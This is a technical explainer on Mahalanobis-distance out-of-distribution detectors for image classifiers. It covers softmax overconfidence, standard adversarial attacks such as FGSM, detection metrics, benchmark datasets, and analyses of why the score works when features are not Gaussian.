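# Mahalanobis-distance detectors on hidden features, and whether training them with adversarial examples improves out-of-distribution detection

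## What are out-of-distribution inputs and adversarial examples, and how is a detector scored?

An image classifier assigns every input to one of a fixed list of classes, even if the input belongs to none of them. A network trained on photographs of animals and vehicles will label a photograph of a house number "truck" or "bird", often with high probability. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means identifying such inputs so that a person or another system can take over. The usual approach leaves the classifier unchanged and adds a detector, which computes a score for each input from values inside the network and rejects the input if the score is too low.

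*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) proposed a detector that scores an input by the Mahalanobis distance between its hidden features (the numbers a network computes at an inner layer) and the nearest training class. The full version has some settings that the user must fit on abnormal inputs, which can be real outliers or adversarial examples (ordinary images altered to make the classifier err).

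### From features to probabilities

The penultimate layer of a classifier turns an input $x$ into a list of features $f(x)$. The final layer holds a weight vector $w_c$ and an offset $b_c$ for each class $c$, and combines them with the features into one number per class, the logit $z_c = w_c^\top f(x) + b_c$. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities:

$$P(y=c \mid x) = \frac{\exp(z_c)}{\sum_{k}\exp(z_k)}$$

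With three classes and logits of 5, 2 and 1, the first class gets a probability of about 94%. If all three logits double, it gets 99.7%. The probabilities always sum to one over the known classes, so none can be assigned to "none of these". A class gets a high probability whenever its logit is well above the others. This can happen even when the input doesn't resemble the training data, if its features are large and happen to point in the direction of that class's weights.

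Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, trace much of this overconfidence to the exponential function in softmax, which turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities. When they fed random noise to a handwritten-digit classifier, its average top probability was 91%.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that the problem is inherent in networks built on the ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Most modern networks are of this kind. Such a network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region its logits are linear in the input, apart from a constant. When almost any input is multiplied by a growing number $\alpha$, it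 eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, the gaps between the logits grow in proportion to $\alpha$, so the top probability tends to 100%. The theorem requires a mild condition on the weights and, more importantly, an unbounded input space. It therefore does not apply directly to images, because pixels have a minimum and a maximum value.

For images, the evidence comes from experiments. Hein and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small animal and vehicle photographs, and found that its top probability averaged 95% on CIFAR-10 test images, 80% on house numbers and 83% on smoothed noise. They also proved that a different kind of classifier, whose output depends on the distance from the input to stored training points, gives nearly equal probabilities to all classes when the input is far enough away. This gives some support to scores based on distance.

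### Near and far outliers

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input, or outlier, comes from a different source than the classifier's training data, while an in-distribution input comes from the same source. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, makes this more precise by defining outliers by their classes. For a classifier of animals, a picture of a car is an outlier, but a blurred picture of a dog is not, because "dog" is still the right answer. Two datasets with different names can share classes. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from one of their outlier sets because the images overlapped with the CIFAR classes.

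They also divide outliers into near and far. Near outliers closely resemble the training data. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, these are photographs of other individual objects, such as apples or bottles. Far outliers, such as digits, textures or scenery, differ in both content and simple pixel statistics, which makes them easier to detect. The division is still used, for example in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), but it is partly a convention. ImageNet's thousand classes are so varied that resemblance is too difficult to judge, so both works sort its outlier sets by how hard they are to detect.

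### Adversarial examples

To make an adversarial example, an attacker takes an input that the classifier labels correctly and changes it slightly, often too slightly for a person to see, so that the classifier mislabels it. Unlike an out-of-distribution input, the altered input still belongs to one of the known classes.

The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced. Let $J(x,y)$ be the classifier's loss, a number that is large when the classifier gives the true label $y$ a low probability. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ gives, for every pixel, the direction of change that raises the loss. FGSM keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every pixel by the same amount $\epsilon$:

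$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,y)\big)$$

Goodfellow and colleagues attribute its success to many small effects adding up. If a logit were a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, with weights of average size $m$, the best such step would shift it by $\epsilon m n$. A CIFAR image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). With $m = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the logit would move by about 3, which multiplies its exponential by roughly twenty, although no pixel value changes by more than 0.01. In their test on CIFAR-10, with $\epsilon = 0.1$, a network misclassified 87% of the altered images and gave the wrong labels an average probability of 97%.

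Three other attacks recur in the experiments:

- The basic iterative method (BIM), from Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, repeats FGSM in small steps and clips the result so that no pixel strays more than $\epsilon$ from its original value.
- DeepFool, from Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, uses geometric formulas to look for the closest image that the classifier gets wrong.
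- The Carlini-Wagner attack (CW), which comes from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), runs a slower numerical search that trades the size of the change against how firmly the classifier errs.

FGSM needs the least computation of the four attacks and is the least reliable. Lee and colleagues attacked a ResNet, a common type of image network, that classified 94% of clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly. FGSM reduced its accuracy to 24%, and each of the other attacks reduced it to below 1%. CW's pixel changes were about a third the size of FGSM's.

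### Two rival scores

The oldest score in regular use is the maximum softmax probability, which is the probability the classifier assigns to its predicted class. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it as a baseline despite the overconfidence they had documented. A detector only has to rank inputs, so an average score of 91% on noise does little harm if real digits score higher. In that experiment, a randomly chosen digit scored higher than a randomly chosen noise image about 90% of the time.

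ODIN, from Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, keeps the same idea and makes two adjustments. One is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a constant $T$ before the softmax:

$$S(x;T) = \max_c \frac{\exp(z_c/T)}{\sum_k \exp(z_k/T)}$$

At $T = 1$ the probability saturates: a lead of 10 over the other logits and a lead of 20 both give practically 100%. When $T$ is very large, $\exp(z/T)$ is close to $1 + z/T$, and for $C$ classes the score becomes approximately

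$$S(x;T) \approx \frac{1}{C}\left(1 + \frac{z_{\max} - \bar z}{T}\right)$$

where $\bar z$ is the average logit. The score now grows steadily with the lead, so the detector can tell 10 from 20.

The other adjustment is a small change to the input before scoring:

$$\tilde x = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log S(x;T)\big)$$

This reverses FGSM by pushing each image towards the class the network has already predicted. The scores of in-distribution images tend to rise more than those of outliers, which widens the gap between them. With a DenseNet (another standard image network) trained on CIFAR-10, and cropped TinyImageNet images as outliers, ODIN cut the share of missed outliers from 34.7% to 4.3% at a threshold that let 95% of in-distribution images through.

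### Counting hits and misses

Suppose a test contains 1,000 in-distribution images and 1,000 outliers, and the detector gives each image a score, with higher scores meaning more normal. If 950 of the in-distribution images score above the threshold and 600 of the outliers score below it, the true negative rate at 95% true positive rate (TNR at 95% TPR) is 60%. "Positive" here means in-distribution, so the figure is the share of outliers caught when 5% of in-distribution images raise a false alarm. Some papers instead report the share missed, which is 40% in this case.

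The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no threshold. It is the percentage of all possible pairs of a normal image and an outlier in which the normal image has the higher score. If the normal image scores higher in 900,000 of a million pairs, the AUROC is 90%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The two measures can differ widely. If a detector scores 800 of 1,000 outliers below every normal image and the other 200 above every normal image, its AUROC and TNR are both 80%. If it instead scores all 1,000 outliers above the lowest 200 normal images and below the other 800, its AUROC is still 80%, but its TNR is zero, because a threshold that lets 950 normal images pass also lets every outlier through. Real results show a milder form of this. In Lee and colleagues' test of a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as outliers, the maximum softmax probability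 had an AUROC of 89.9% but caught only 40.2% of the outliers at the 95% threshold.

Users would care how common outliers are, but neither measure depends on it. With 100,000 normal inputs and 100 outliers, the 95% threshold produces 5,000 false alarms and at most 100 correct ones.

### The datasets

Most of the experiments use five collections of small colour images.

| Dataset | What it shows | Size |
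|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ten classes of animals and vehicles | 50,000 training and 10,000 test images |
| CIFAR-100 | A hundred finer classes, mostly of objects and living things | 50,000 training and 10,000 test images |
| SVHN | Digits from photographs of house numbers | 73,257 training and 26,032 test images |
| TinyImageNet | Objects from 200 ImageNet classes | 10,000 test images |
| LSUN | Ten kinds of scene, such as classrooms | 10,000 test images |

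Each of the first three datasets serves in turn as training data. For example, when a classifier is trained on SVHN, CIFAR-10 becomes the outlier set. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) notes that CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have no classes in common. But both come from one larger collection of images, so they differ in little besides subject matter, which makes them near outliers for each other. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, Zhang and colleagues count TinyImageNet as near and SVHN as far. Their CIFAR benchmarks don't include LSUN, but they place another set of scene photographs in the far group.

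The original TinyImageNet and LSUN images are larger than 32 × 32 pixels, so Liang and colleagues made one version of each dataset by cropping and another by shrinking. Lee and colleagues tested on shrunken images. Zhang and colleagues later excluded Liang's shrunken versions because they contain obvious artifacts that make detection trivial. A detector may score well on them by picking up traces of the resizing, so a high score is weak evidence that it can detect unfamiliar objects.

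### Setting up a detector before the outliers arrive

Choosing the 95% threshold takes only normal images, but other settings are harder to choose. ODIN needs a temperature and a step size. Liang and colleagues chose them by trying ten temperatures and 21 step sizes on 1,000 images held out from each outlier dataset, then tested on the rest of that dataset. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) points out that this yields a separate step size for every outlier dataset in the benchmark. Someone running a classifier in the real world can't do this, because they don't have sample images from the same source as the next outlier. They also can't collect examples of every possible outlier. Liang and colleagues note that there can be infinitely many, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) calls modelling all unknown distributions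 intractable.

Liang and colleagues report that the choice of outliers for tuning appears to be unimportant. Lee and colleagues found that ODIN detected fewer outliers when they tuned it on FGSM images instead of real outliers. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, the share of LSUN images it caught fell from 96.2% to 92.9%. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, the share of SVHN images it caught fell from 62.7% to 12.2%, which is worse than the 20.3% caught by using the maximum softmax probability without tuning. The two findings are compatible, since FGSM images may be a poorer guide to real outliers than other real outliers are.

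When Zhang and colleagues tuned their detectors on outliers whose classes do not appear in the test, ODIN largely lost its advantage over the maximum softmax probability baseline. On CIFAR-10, ODIN had an AUROC of 82.9% for near outliers and 88.0% for far ones, compared with 88.0% and 90.7% for the baseline. On CIFAR-100 the two were about level. The networks and outlier sets differed from those in the original experiments, so the change cannot be attributed to tuning alone. Still, Zhang and colleagues regard tuning on test outliers as a source of overoptimistic results, and list the 2018 Mahalanobis paper among the works that did it.

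## How does the Mahalanobis score work?

Unlike ODIN, the simplest form of the Mahalanobis score has no settings to tune on outliers. It uses the features from one layer of a trained classifier, normally the penultimate one. The classifier's labelled training images are used to estimate the average features of each class and how much features vary around those averages. An input gets a low score if its features lie far from every class average, and the same gap counts for more in directions where features normally vary less. The statistician P. C. Mahalanobis introduced this kind of distance in 1936 to compare skull measurements.

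### Fitting and scoring

Lee and colleagues run every training image through the network and average the features within each class. If class $c$ has $N_c$ training images, its mean is

$$\hat\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} f(x_i)$$

They then compute how the features of all $N$ training images vary around these means:

$$\hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c \sum_{i:\,y_i=c} \big(f(x_i)-\hat\mu_c\big)\big(f(x_i)-\hat\mu_c\big)^\top$$

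This is called the tied covariance matrix because all classes share it. Its diagonal holds the variance of each feature, and the other entries measure how much pairs of features rise and fall together. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, point out that this matrix differs from the covariance of the whole dataset because the formula subtracts each class's own mean, so differences between class means don't count as variation.

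For a new input $x$, the detector computes a squared distance to each class,

$$d_c^2(x) = \big(f(x)-\hat\mu_c\big)^\top \hat\Sigma^{-1} \big(f(x)-\hat\mu_c\big)$$

and the score is minus the smallest of them:

$$M(x) = \max_c\,\big(-d_c^2(x)\big)$$

The highest possible score is zero, which an input gets if its features equal a class mean. As with the other scores, the detector rejects any input whose score falls below a threshold.

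### An example with two features

Suppose a network has only two features and two equally common classes, with means $(0,0)$ and $(6,0)$. The tied covariance is diagonal, with variances 4 and 0.04, so the standard deviations are 2 and 0.2. The squared distance is then

$$d_c^2 = \frac{(f_1-\mu_{c,1})^2}{4} + \frac{(f_2-\mu_{c,2})^2}{0.04}$$

| Point | Ordinary distance to nearest mean | $d^2$ to $(0,0)$ | $d^2$ to $(6,0)$ | Score |
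|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(3,0)$ | 3 | 2.25 | 2.25 | −2.25 |
| $(0,1)$ | 1 | 25 | 34 | −25 |

The point $(0,1)$ is closer to a class mean than $(3,0)$ is in ordinary distance, but it lies five standard deviations away, in a direction in which the features hardly vary. The point $(3,0)$ is only 1.5 standard deviations from either mean. If the classes are Gaussian, about 32% of a class's points lie further out than $(3,0)$, and about four in a million lie further out than $(0,1)$. A threshold of −6 would accept at least 95% of normal points, including $(3,0)$, and reject $(0,1)$. A detector based on ordinary distance would rank $(3,0)$ as the more unusual point.

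Using the covariance of the whole dataset would make a point well outside both classes, such as $(-6,0)$, look less unusual than it is, because the gap between the class means would raise the first variance from 4 to 13.

The Mahalanobis distance also accounts for correlations between features. For example, a class might have mean $(0,0)$ and two features, each with variance 1, whose correlation is 0.8. The points $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ are equally far from the mean in Euclidean distance, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are about 1.1 and 10. The second point scores higher because its two values are typical separately but rarely occur together.

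Real networks have many more features. The ResNet that Lee and colleagues used has 512 at its penultimate layer, so its scores are larger. Over the training set, the average squared distance from an image to its own class mean exactly equals the number of features, here 512, whether or not the features are Gaussian. This is because, by the definition of the covariance, each independent direction in feature space contributes an average of 1, however little the features vary along it.

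### Distance as density

With $n$ features, a Gaussian with mean $\mu_c$ and covariance $\Sigma$ has the log density

$$\log p(f \mid c) = -\tfrac12 d_c^2 - \tfrac12\log|\Sigma| - \tfrac n2 \log 2\pi$$

Rearranging this for the nearest class gives

$$M(x) = 2\max_c \log p(f(x)\mid c) + \log|\Sigma| + n\log 2\pi$$

The last two terms are the same for every input, so the score ranks inputs exactly as the density of the nearest class would. This relies on the tied covariance, because if each class had its own matrix, $|\Sigma_c|$ would vary between classes, and the nearest class might not be the one with the highest density.

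*Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests* (2022) describes the fitted model as a Gaussian mixture, in which the density of a feature vector is a weighted average of the class densities. The Mahalanobis score keeps only the largest term of that average. With ten equally common classes, this changes the log density by at most $\log 10 \approx 2.3$, or 4.6 on the scale of squared distances, which is a small change when those distances are in the hundreds.

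The score also uses only the distance to the nearest class. *MahaVar* (2026), a later variant of the method, detects outliers using the variance of the Mahalanobis distances across classes.

### Why Gaussians?

A connection with softmax motivates the Gaussian model. Ng's *CS229 Lecture notes* distinguish discriminative classifiers, which learn only the probability of each label given the input, from generative ones, which model what each class looks like and then apply Bayes' rule. A softmax classifier is discriminative, but Lee and colleagues derive a generative classifier from its features without retraining the network.

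Let $\beta_c$ be the share of inputs that belong to class $c$. If every class is Gaussian with the same covariance, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(y=c\mid f) = \frac{\beta_c \exp\!\big(-\tfrac12 d_c^2\big)}{\sum_k \beta_k \exp\!\big(-\tfrac12 d_k^2\big)}$$

The squared distance expands into three terms:

$$d_c^2 = f^\top\Sigma^{-1}f \;-\; 2\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}f \;+\; \mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$$

The quadratic term $f^\top\Sigma^{-1}f$ does not depend on the class. It contributes the same factor to the numerator and to every term of the denominator, so it cancels. What remains is

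$$P(y=c\mid f) = \frac{\exp(w_c^\top f + b_c)}{\sum_k \exp(w_k^\top f + b_k)}$$

with

$$w_c = \Sigma^{-1}\mu_c, \qquad b_c = -\tfrac12\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c + \log\beta_c$$

This has the form of a softmax layer. If the classes had different covariances, the quadratic terms would not cancel, and no layer with linear logits could reproduce the result. Sharing the matrix is also practical because a covariance matrix estimated from one CIFAR-100 class would have no inverse. Each class has 500 training images, fewer than the ResNet's 512 features.

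The cancelled term also explains how the score can detect outliers that softmax misses. In the two-feature example, the difference between the logits is $1.5f_1 - 4.5$, which does not depend on the second feature. Softmax therefore gives both $(0,1)$ and $(0,100)$ a 98.9% probability of belonging to the first class. It gives $(3,0)$ only 50%, so the maximum softmax probability ranks $(0,1)$ as more normal than $(3,0)$. The Mahalanobis score keeps the quadratic term, which grows as the features move away from the data.

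However, a high Mahalanobis score does not mean that the classifier is right. The point $(3,0)$ is typical of the data but equally likely to belong to either class. Mucsányi and colleagues suggest comparing the distances to the two nearest classes to measure this uncertainty about the label.

### What the softmax form does not prove

The derivation shows that Gaussian classes with a tied covariance lead to softmax probabilities, but not that softmax probabilities require Gaussian classes. Lee and colleagues still conclude from it that the features of a trained softmax classifier "might also follow" Gaussian distributions.

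Ng gives a counterexample using the Poisson distribution, which describes counts such as the number of calls in an hour. Suppose two equally common classes produce counts with averages $\lambda_0$ and $\lambda_1$. The log odds of the second class, given a count $k$, are

$$\log\frac{P(y=1\mid k)}{P(y=0\mid k)} = k\log\frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_0} - (\lambda_1-\lambda_0)$$

The log odds are linear in $k$, as they would be for Gaussian classes, because the factorial in the Poisson formula cancels the way the quadratic term does for Gaussians. But the counts are not Gaussian, and Ng notes that fitting Gaussians to such data may or may not work well.

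The problem extends beyond this example, because multiplying any feature density $p(f)$ by the softmax probabilities gives a consistent joint distribution of features and labels. The final layer's weights therefore don't restrict which feature vectors are common and which are rare, but an outlier detector has to estimate this.

Training might still produce Gaussian features, but *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (2019) argues that nothing in the optimisation guarantees this. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, call the assumption of a tied covariance implausible.

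A NIPS 2018 reviewer of Lee and colleagues' paper pointed out this gap before publication. The reviewer listed "No analysis" among the major issues, and asked whether the Gaussian assumption was reasonable and why every class should have the same covariance. The reviewer doubted the assumption most for the earlier layers, which the full method also uses. After reading the reply, the reviewer praised the method's simplicity and results but still wanted more analysis and clearer justifications.

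### Testing the model by its accuracy

The main evidence that Lee and colleagues offer for the Gaussian model is that it classifies well. They assign each test image to the class with the smallest Mahalanobis distance and compare the accuracy of this nearest-mean rule with that of the original softmax layer:

| Training data | Network | Softmax accuracy | Nearest-mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
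| CIFAR-10 | ResNet | 93.61% | 94.13% |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet | 95.16% | 94.76% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet | 78.08% | 77.86% |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet | 77.64% | 74.01% |
| SVHN | ResNet | 96.62% | 96.58% |
| SVHN | DenseNet | 96.42% | 96.32% |
| ImageNet | ResNet, 18 layers | 68.69% | 63.32% |
| ImageNet | ResNet, 101 layers | 75.66% | 73.49% |

The two rules perform almost equally well on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and the nearest-mean rule does slightly better with the CIFAR-10 ResNet. Generative classifiers trained from scratch usually do much worse than discriminative ones, but the nearest-mean rule has a much easier task because it uses features the network learned by training a softmax layer to separate the classes.

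The rule does worse with more classes. It trails by 3.6 percentage points with the CIFAR-100 DenseNet and by 5.4 points with the smaller ImageNet network. Lee and colleagues observe that the ImageNet gap narrows to 2.2 points in the larger network, which also fits its training data better, and suggest that the Gaussian model fits stronger features better. This comparison covers only two networks, so it is weak evidence for a trend.

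For ImageNet they also added a term for how common each class is. Their published formula adds the logarithm of the class's share of the training data to the squared distance, but Bayes' rule requires subtracting twice that logarithm, as the lecture notes of Bloch, Davenport and Romberg (2024) show. The effect should be small, because most ImageNet classes have similar numbers of training images.

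The gaps are informative because both rules would make the same decisions if the Gaussian model were correct and the final layer matched it. The weights would then satisfy $w_c = \Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$, apart from a shift common to all classes. The decisions clearly differ for the CIFAR-100 DenseNet. Lee and colleagues found that a weighted combination of the two classifiers raised accuracy there from 74.01% to 77.71%, about the same as softmax alone.

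Salehi and colleagues treat the comparable accuracy as support for the Gaussian assumption, but the support is weak because accuracy depends only on where the boundaries between classes fall. In the two-feature example, both class means have the same second coordinate, so the nearest-mean rule ignores the second feature. The decision to reject $(0,1)$ depends only on that feature, whose distribution could have any shape without affecting the accuracy.

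Agreement with a discriminative classifier also doesn't show that the fitted densities are right. Penn State's *Connection between LDA and logistic regression* compares a tied Gaussian model with logistic regression, the two-class form of softmax, in an example with one feature. The Gaussian model puts the boundary between the classes at −0.19 and logistic regression puts it at −0.25, but the best position is −0.78.

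Lee and colleagues also show a two-dimensional map of the CIFAR-10 features, where the ten classes form separate clusters. One reviewer called this "kind of obvious". A classifier with 94% accuracy must separate its classes, and separate clusters are not necessarily Gaussian.

There is better evidence that the covariance matrix is useful, whatever the shape of the classes. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues trained a ResNet on half of the CIFAR-100 classes, then added the other half one at a time, computing a mean for each new class and updating the tied covariance without retraining the network. They plotted accuracy on the old classes against accuracy on the new ones. The area under this curve was 40.0% for the Mahalanobis rule, 32.9% for a rule that used ordinary distance to the class means, and 32.7% for a softmax layer updated with the new classes.

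### What the plain score needs

To fit the plain score, a user needs the trained network, its training images and their labels. One pass through the data is enough, because the covariance can also be written as

$$\hat\Sigma = \frac1N\Big(\sum_i f(x_i)f(x_i)^\top - \sum_c N_c\,\hat\mu_c\hat\mu_c^\top\Big)$$

and a program can build up both sums as the images go through. For the CIFAR-10 ResNet, the result is ten means and one matrix, about 267,000 numbers in total. The user needs no outliers or adversarial examples. The need for training data can still be an obstacle, for instance when someone has downloaded a network without the images used to train it.

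The score also depends on what the network has learned to represent. If an outlier and a normal image produce the same features, they get the same score, however different they look. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* raises the related objection that outliers are usually defined by the distribution of images, while this method tests the distribution of features.

Lee and colleagues tested the plain score on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN house numbers as outliers:

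| Score | TNR at 95% TPR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 32.5% | 89.9% |
| Plain Mahalanobis score | 54.5% | 93.9% |
| ODIN, tuned on SVHN images | 86.6% | 96.7% |

The comparison between the first two scores is fair because neither had access to outliers, and the Mahalanobis score caught considerably more. Mucsányi and colleagues warn against concluding from this one setup that it is always better. ODIN did better still, but it was tuned. With input pre-processing and features from several layers, both of which require tuning, the Mahalanobis detector caught 96.4%.

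## Why does the score work when the features are not Gaussian?

The Mahalanobis score assumes that each class is Gaussian and that all classes share a covariance. Trained networks often violate both assumptions, yet the score can still detect outliers well. Kamoi and Kobayashi attribute this to directions in feature space that the classifier barely uses. Normal images vary little in those directions, so even a small deviation along them is enough to identify an outlier.

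### Why the classes should not share a covariance

Kamoi and Kobayashi object to the tied covariance because of how the final layer computes its logits. Apart from its offset, the logit for class $c$ is the inner product $w_c^\top f$, which grows as the feature vector $f$ gets longer and as it points more nearly in the direction of $w_c$. Each class therefore tends to stretch outwards along its own direction, and together the classes look like spokes. They show this in a handwritten-digit classifier with only two features, where the ellipses of the tied Gaussian model fit the classes badly.

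Suppose one class has variance 9 horizontally and 1 vertically, and a second, equally common class has the reverse. The tied covariance averages the two, so its variance is 5 in both directions. A point 4 units from the first class's mean then has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 3.2, whether it lies horizontally or vertically from the mean. With the class's own covariance, the squared distance would be 1.8 horizontally and 16 vertically.

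The features of large networks violate the assumptions too. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found that the features of a Swin transformer, an image network, trained on ImageNet had much heavier tails than a Gaussian. In a random direction, the variance of a single class typically differed from the shared variance by about half, compared with about a fifth in another transformer trained with a different recipe. Linderman, Chen and Linderman (2025), in *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection*, found that the covariances of all 1,000 ImageNet classes in a third transformer differed by more than chance would produce if the classes shared one matrix.

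These violations seem to matter. In one test at the 95% threshold, the score missed 58.2% of the outliers with Müller and Hein's Swin network but only 31.3% with the network that fitted the assumptions better, even though the Swin network classified more accurately. So a good Gaussian fit may help, but it can't be the whole reason the score works.

### The distance as a sum over directions

For any covariance matrix there is a set of perpendicular directions, the principal components, along which the features are uncorrelated. Let $u_i$ be the $i$-th direction and $\lambda_i$ the variance along it, ordered from largest to smallest. If $y_i = u_i^\top(f(x)-\hat\mu_c)$ is the input's coordinate in that direction, the squared distance becomes

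$$d_c^2(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i}$$

The squared Mahalanobis distance divides the squared deviation along each principal direction by the variance in that direction, so every term averages 1 over the training set. With 512 features, the nine directions of largest variance contribute 9 on average and the other 503 contribute 503, even if the first nine account for most of the variance. Euclidean distance doesn't divide by the variance, so the high-variance directions dominate it.

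Summing hundreds of terms also makes small deviations detectable if they occur in many directions at once. Suppose an outlier's squared coordinates are 20% larger than normal in every direction. Over the first nine components, the sum rises from 9 to 10.8, which is easy to miss because the sum has a standard deviation of about 4 for Gaussian features. Over the other 503 components, the sum rises by about 101, from 503 to 604, while its standard deviation is only about 32.

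### Detection without the class-separating directions

Kamoi and Kobayashi tested their explanation on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. A logistic regression on all 512 components of its features classified 94.1% of images correctly. Using only the first nine components gave the same accuracy, while using only components 10 to 512 gave 20.5%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing.

For detection they used two variants of the score. The partial Mahalanobis distance adds up only some of the terms in the sum. The marginal Mahalanobis distance ignores the class labels, fits a single Gaussian to all the training features and measures the distance to its mean. With SVHN house numbers as outliers, the results were:

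| Score | Components used | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, nearest class | All 512 | 93.92% |
| Mahalanobis, nearest class | 10–512 | 94.05% |
| Mahalanobis, nearest class | 1–9 | 88.09% |
| Marginal Mahalanobis | All 512 | 93.92% |
| Marginal Mahalanobis | 10–512 | 93.94% |
| Ordinary distance to the overall mean | All 512 | 89.33% |

Outliers can be detected using only the components that are nearly useless for classification. Using only the nine components that suffice for classification detects fewer outliers than ordinary distance does. Ignoring the classes does not make detection worse here.

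The classification test and the nearest-class score are not directly comparable because they use different components. The test used components of the variation around the overall mean, whereas the score first subtracts a class mean. The fairest match for the 20.5% accuracy is the marginal distance with components 10 to 512, which still reached 93.94%. The cut-off at nine was also arbitrary, and this test covers one network and one outlier set.

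Kamoi and Kobayashi compared the marginal and original scores more widely, using the full method with several layers and matched tuning. The two were within 0.8 points of each other on all 18 pairs of network and outlier set, although most results were too close to 100% to differ much. Class information mattered more for some adversarial examples. On DeepFool images made for a CIFAR-100 ResNet, ignoring the classes lowered the AUROC from 85.3% to 73.5%.

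Lee and colleagues presented the score as a measure of confidence in the predicted class. These results suggest that it mainly measures how far an input is from the subspace that in-distribution features occupy. This fits the earlier algebra, in which the quadratic term $f^\top\Sigma^{-1}f$ cancels out of the softmax probabilities but remains in the distance.

If so, softmax scores and Mahalanobis scores should complement each other. Kamoi and Kobayashi added ODIN to the marginal score for a CIFAR-100 DenseNet and raised AUROC on TinyImageNet from 97.6% to 98.9%, again with matched tuning. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) similarly combines the maximum softmax probability with the part of the feature vector that lies outside the high-variance directions.

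### Why far outliers are easier to detect

*Data Invariants to Understand Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila, 2021) describes the low-variance directions as approximate invariants, properties that stay nearly constant across the training images. If the training images show animals and vehicles, an image of a house number can break many of these invariants, while a photograph of an unfamiliar animal breaks fewer.

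They tested this with a Mahalanobis detector that used no class labels and took its features from a network pre-trained on ImageNet. When they added components starting from the smallest variance, detection stopped improving once the components covered about 3% of the total variance. When they started from the largest, they had to cover more than 80%. They also fitted the detector to a growing number of CIFAR-10 classes while keeping the number of images fixed. It still detected SVHN and handwritten digits, but got worse at detecting CIFAR-100 images and a held-out CIFAR-10 class. With more classes in the training set, fewer properties of the objects stay constant, so a new kind of object stands out less.

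Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, found the same weakness in a larger ResNet trained on CIFAR-10:

| Outliers | AUROC, tied Mahalanobis | AUROC, ordinary distance to nearest class |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 100.0% | 98.8% |
| SVHN | 91.1% | 93.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.2% | 87.4% |

The Mahalanobis score did nine points worse than ordinary distance on the near outliers. A likely reason is that CIFAR-100 images differ from CIFAR-10 images mostly in what they show, and so in the directions that separate classes. Those directions contribute only a small part of the Mahalanobis sum. But ordinary distance also did slightly better on SVHN, the reverse of Kamoi and Kobayashi's result, so the Mahalanobis score's advantage on far outliers depends on the network.

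Dividing by the variance can also hide a large change in a direction where normal features vary widely. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) suggests that colour changes often fall in such directions, which could explain why some detectors miss visual artefacts that look very different from the ones they catch.

### Fitting a large matrix to few images

The variances are estimates, and with thousands of features they can be poor ones. The ResNet that Maciejewski and colleagues used has 2,048 features, so their covariance matrix has about 2.1 million distinct entries, while CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class.

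To isolate the problem, they simulated Gaussian data with 2,000 independent features, fitted a covariance matrix to 5,000 points, and measured the distances of new points from the same distribution. The new points lay well outside the training points. For Gaussian data with $n$ features and $N$ training points, the average squared distance of a new point is approximately

$$\frac{n}{1-n/N}$$

which is about 3,300 here, compared with 2,000 for the training points. The fitted matrix picks up accidents of the sample, and the score is very sensitive to them because it divides by the variances. If every true variance is 1, random-matrix theory puts the smallest fitted variances at about 0.14, so the score exaggerates squared deviations in those directions roughly sevenfold. The low-variance directions, which seem to matter most for detection, are therefore easily distorted by estimation error.

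The tied covariance helps here, even though it is an implausible description of the classes. Pooling all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images reduces the expected inflation from about 67% to 4%. Linderman and colleagues propose a compromise that gives each class its own covariance but shrinks it towards the shared one by an amount estimated from the data.

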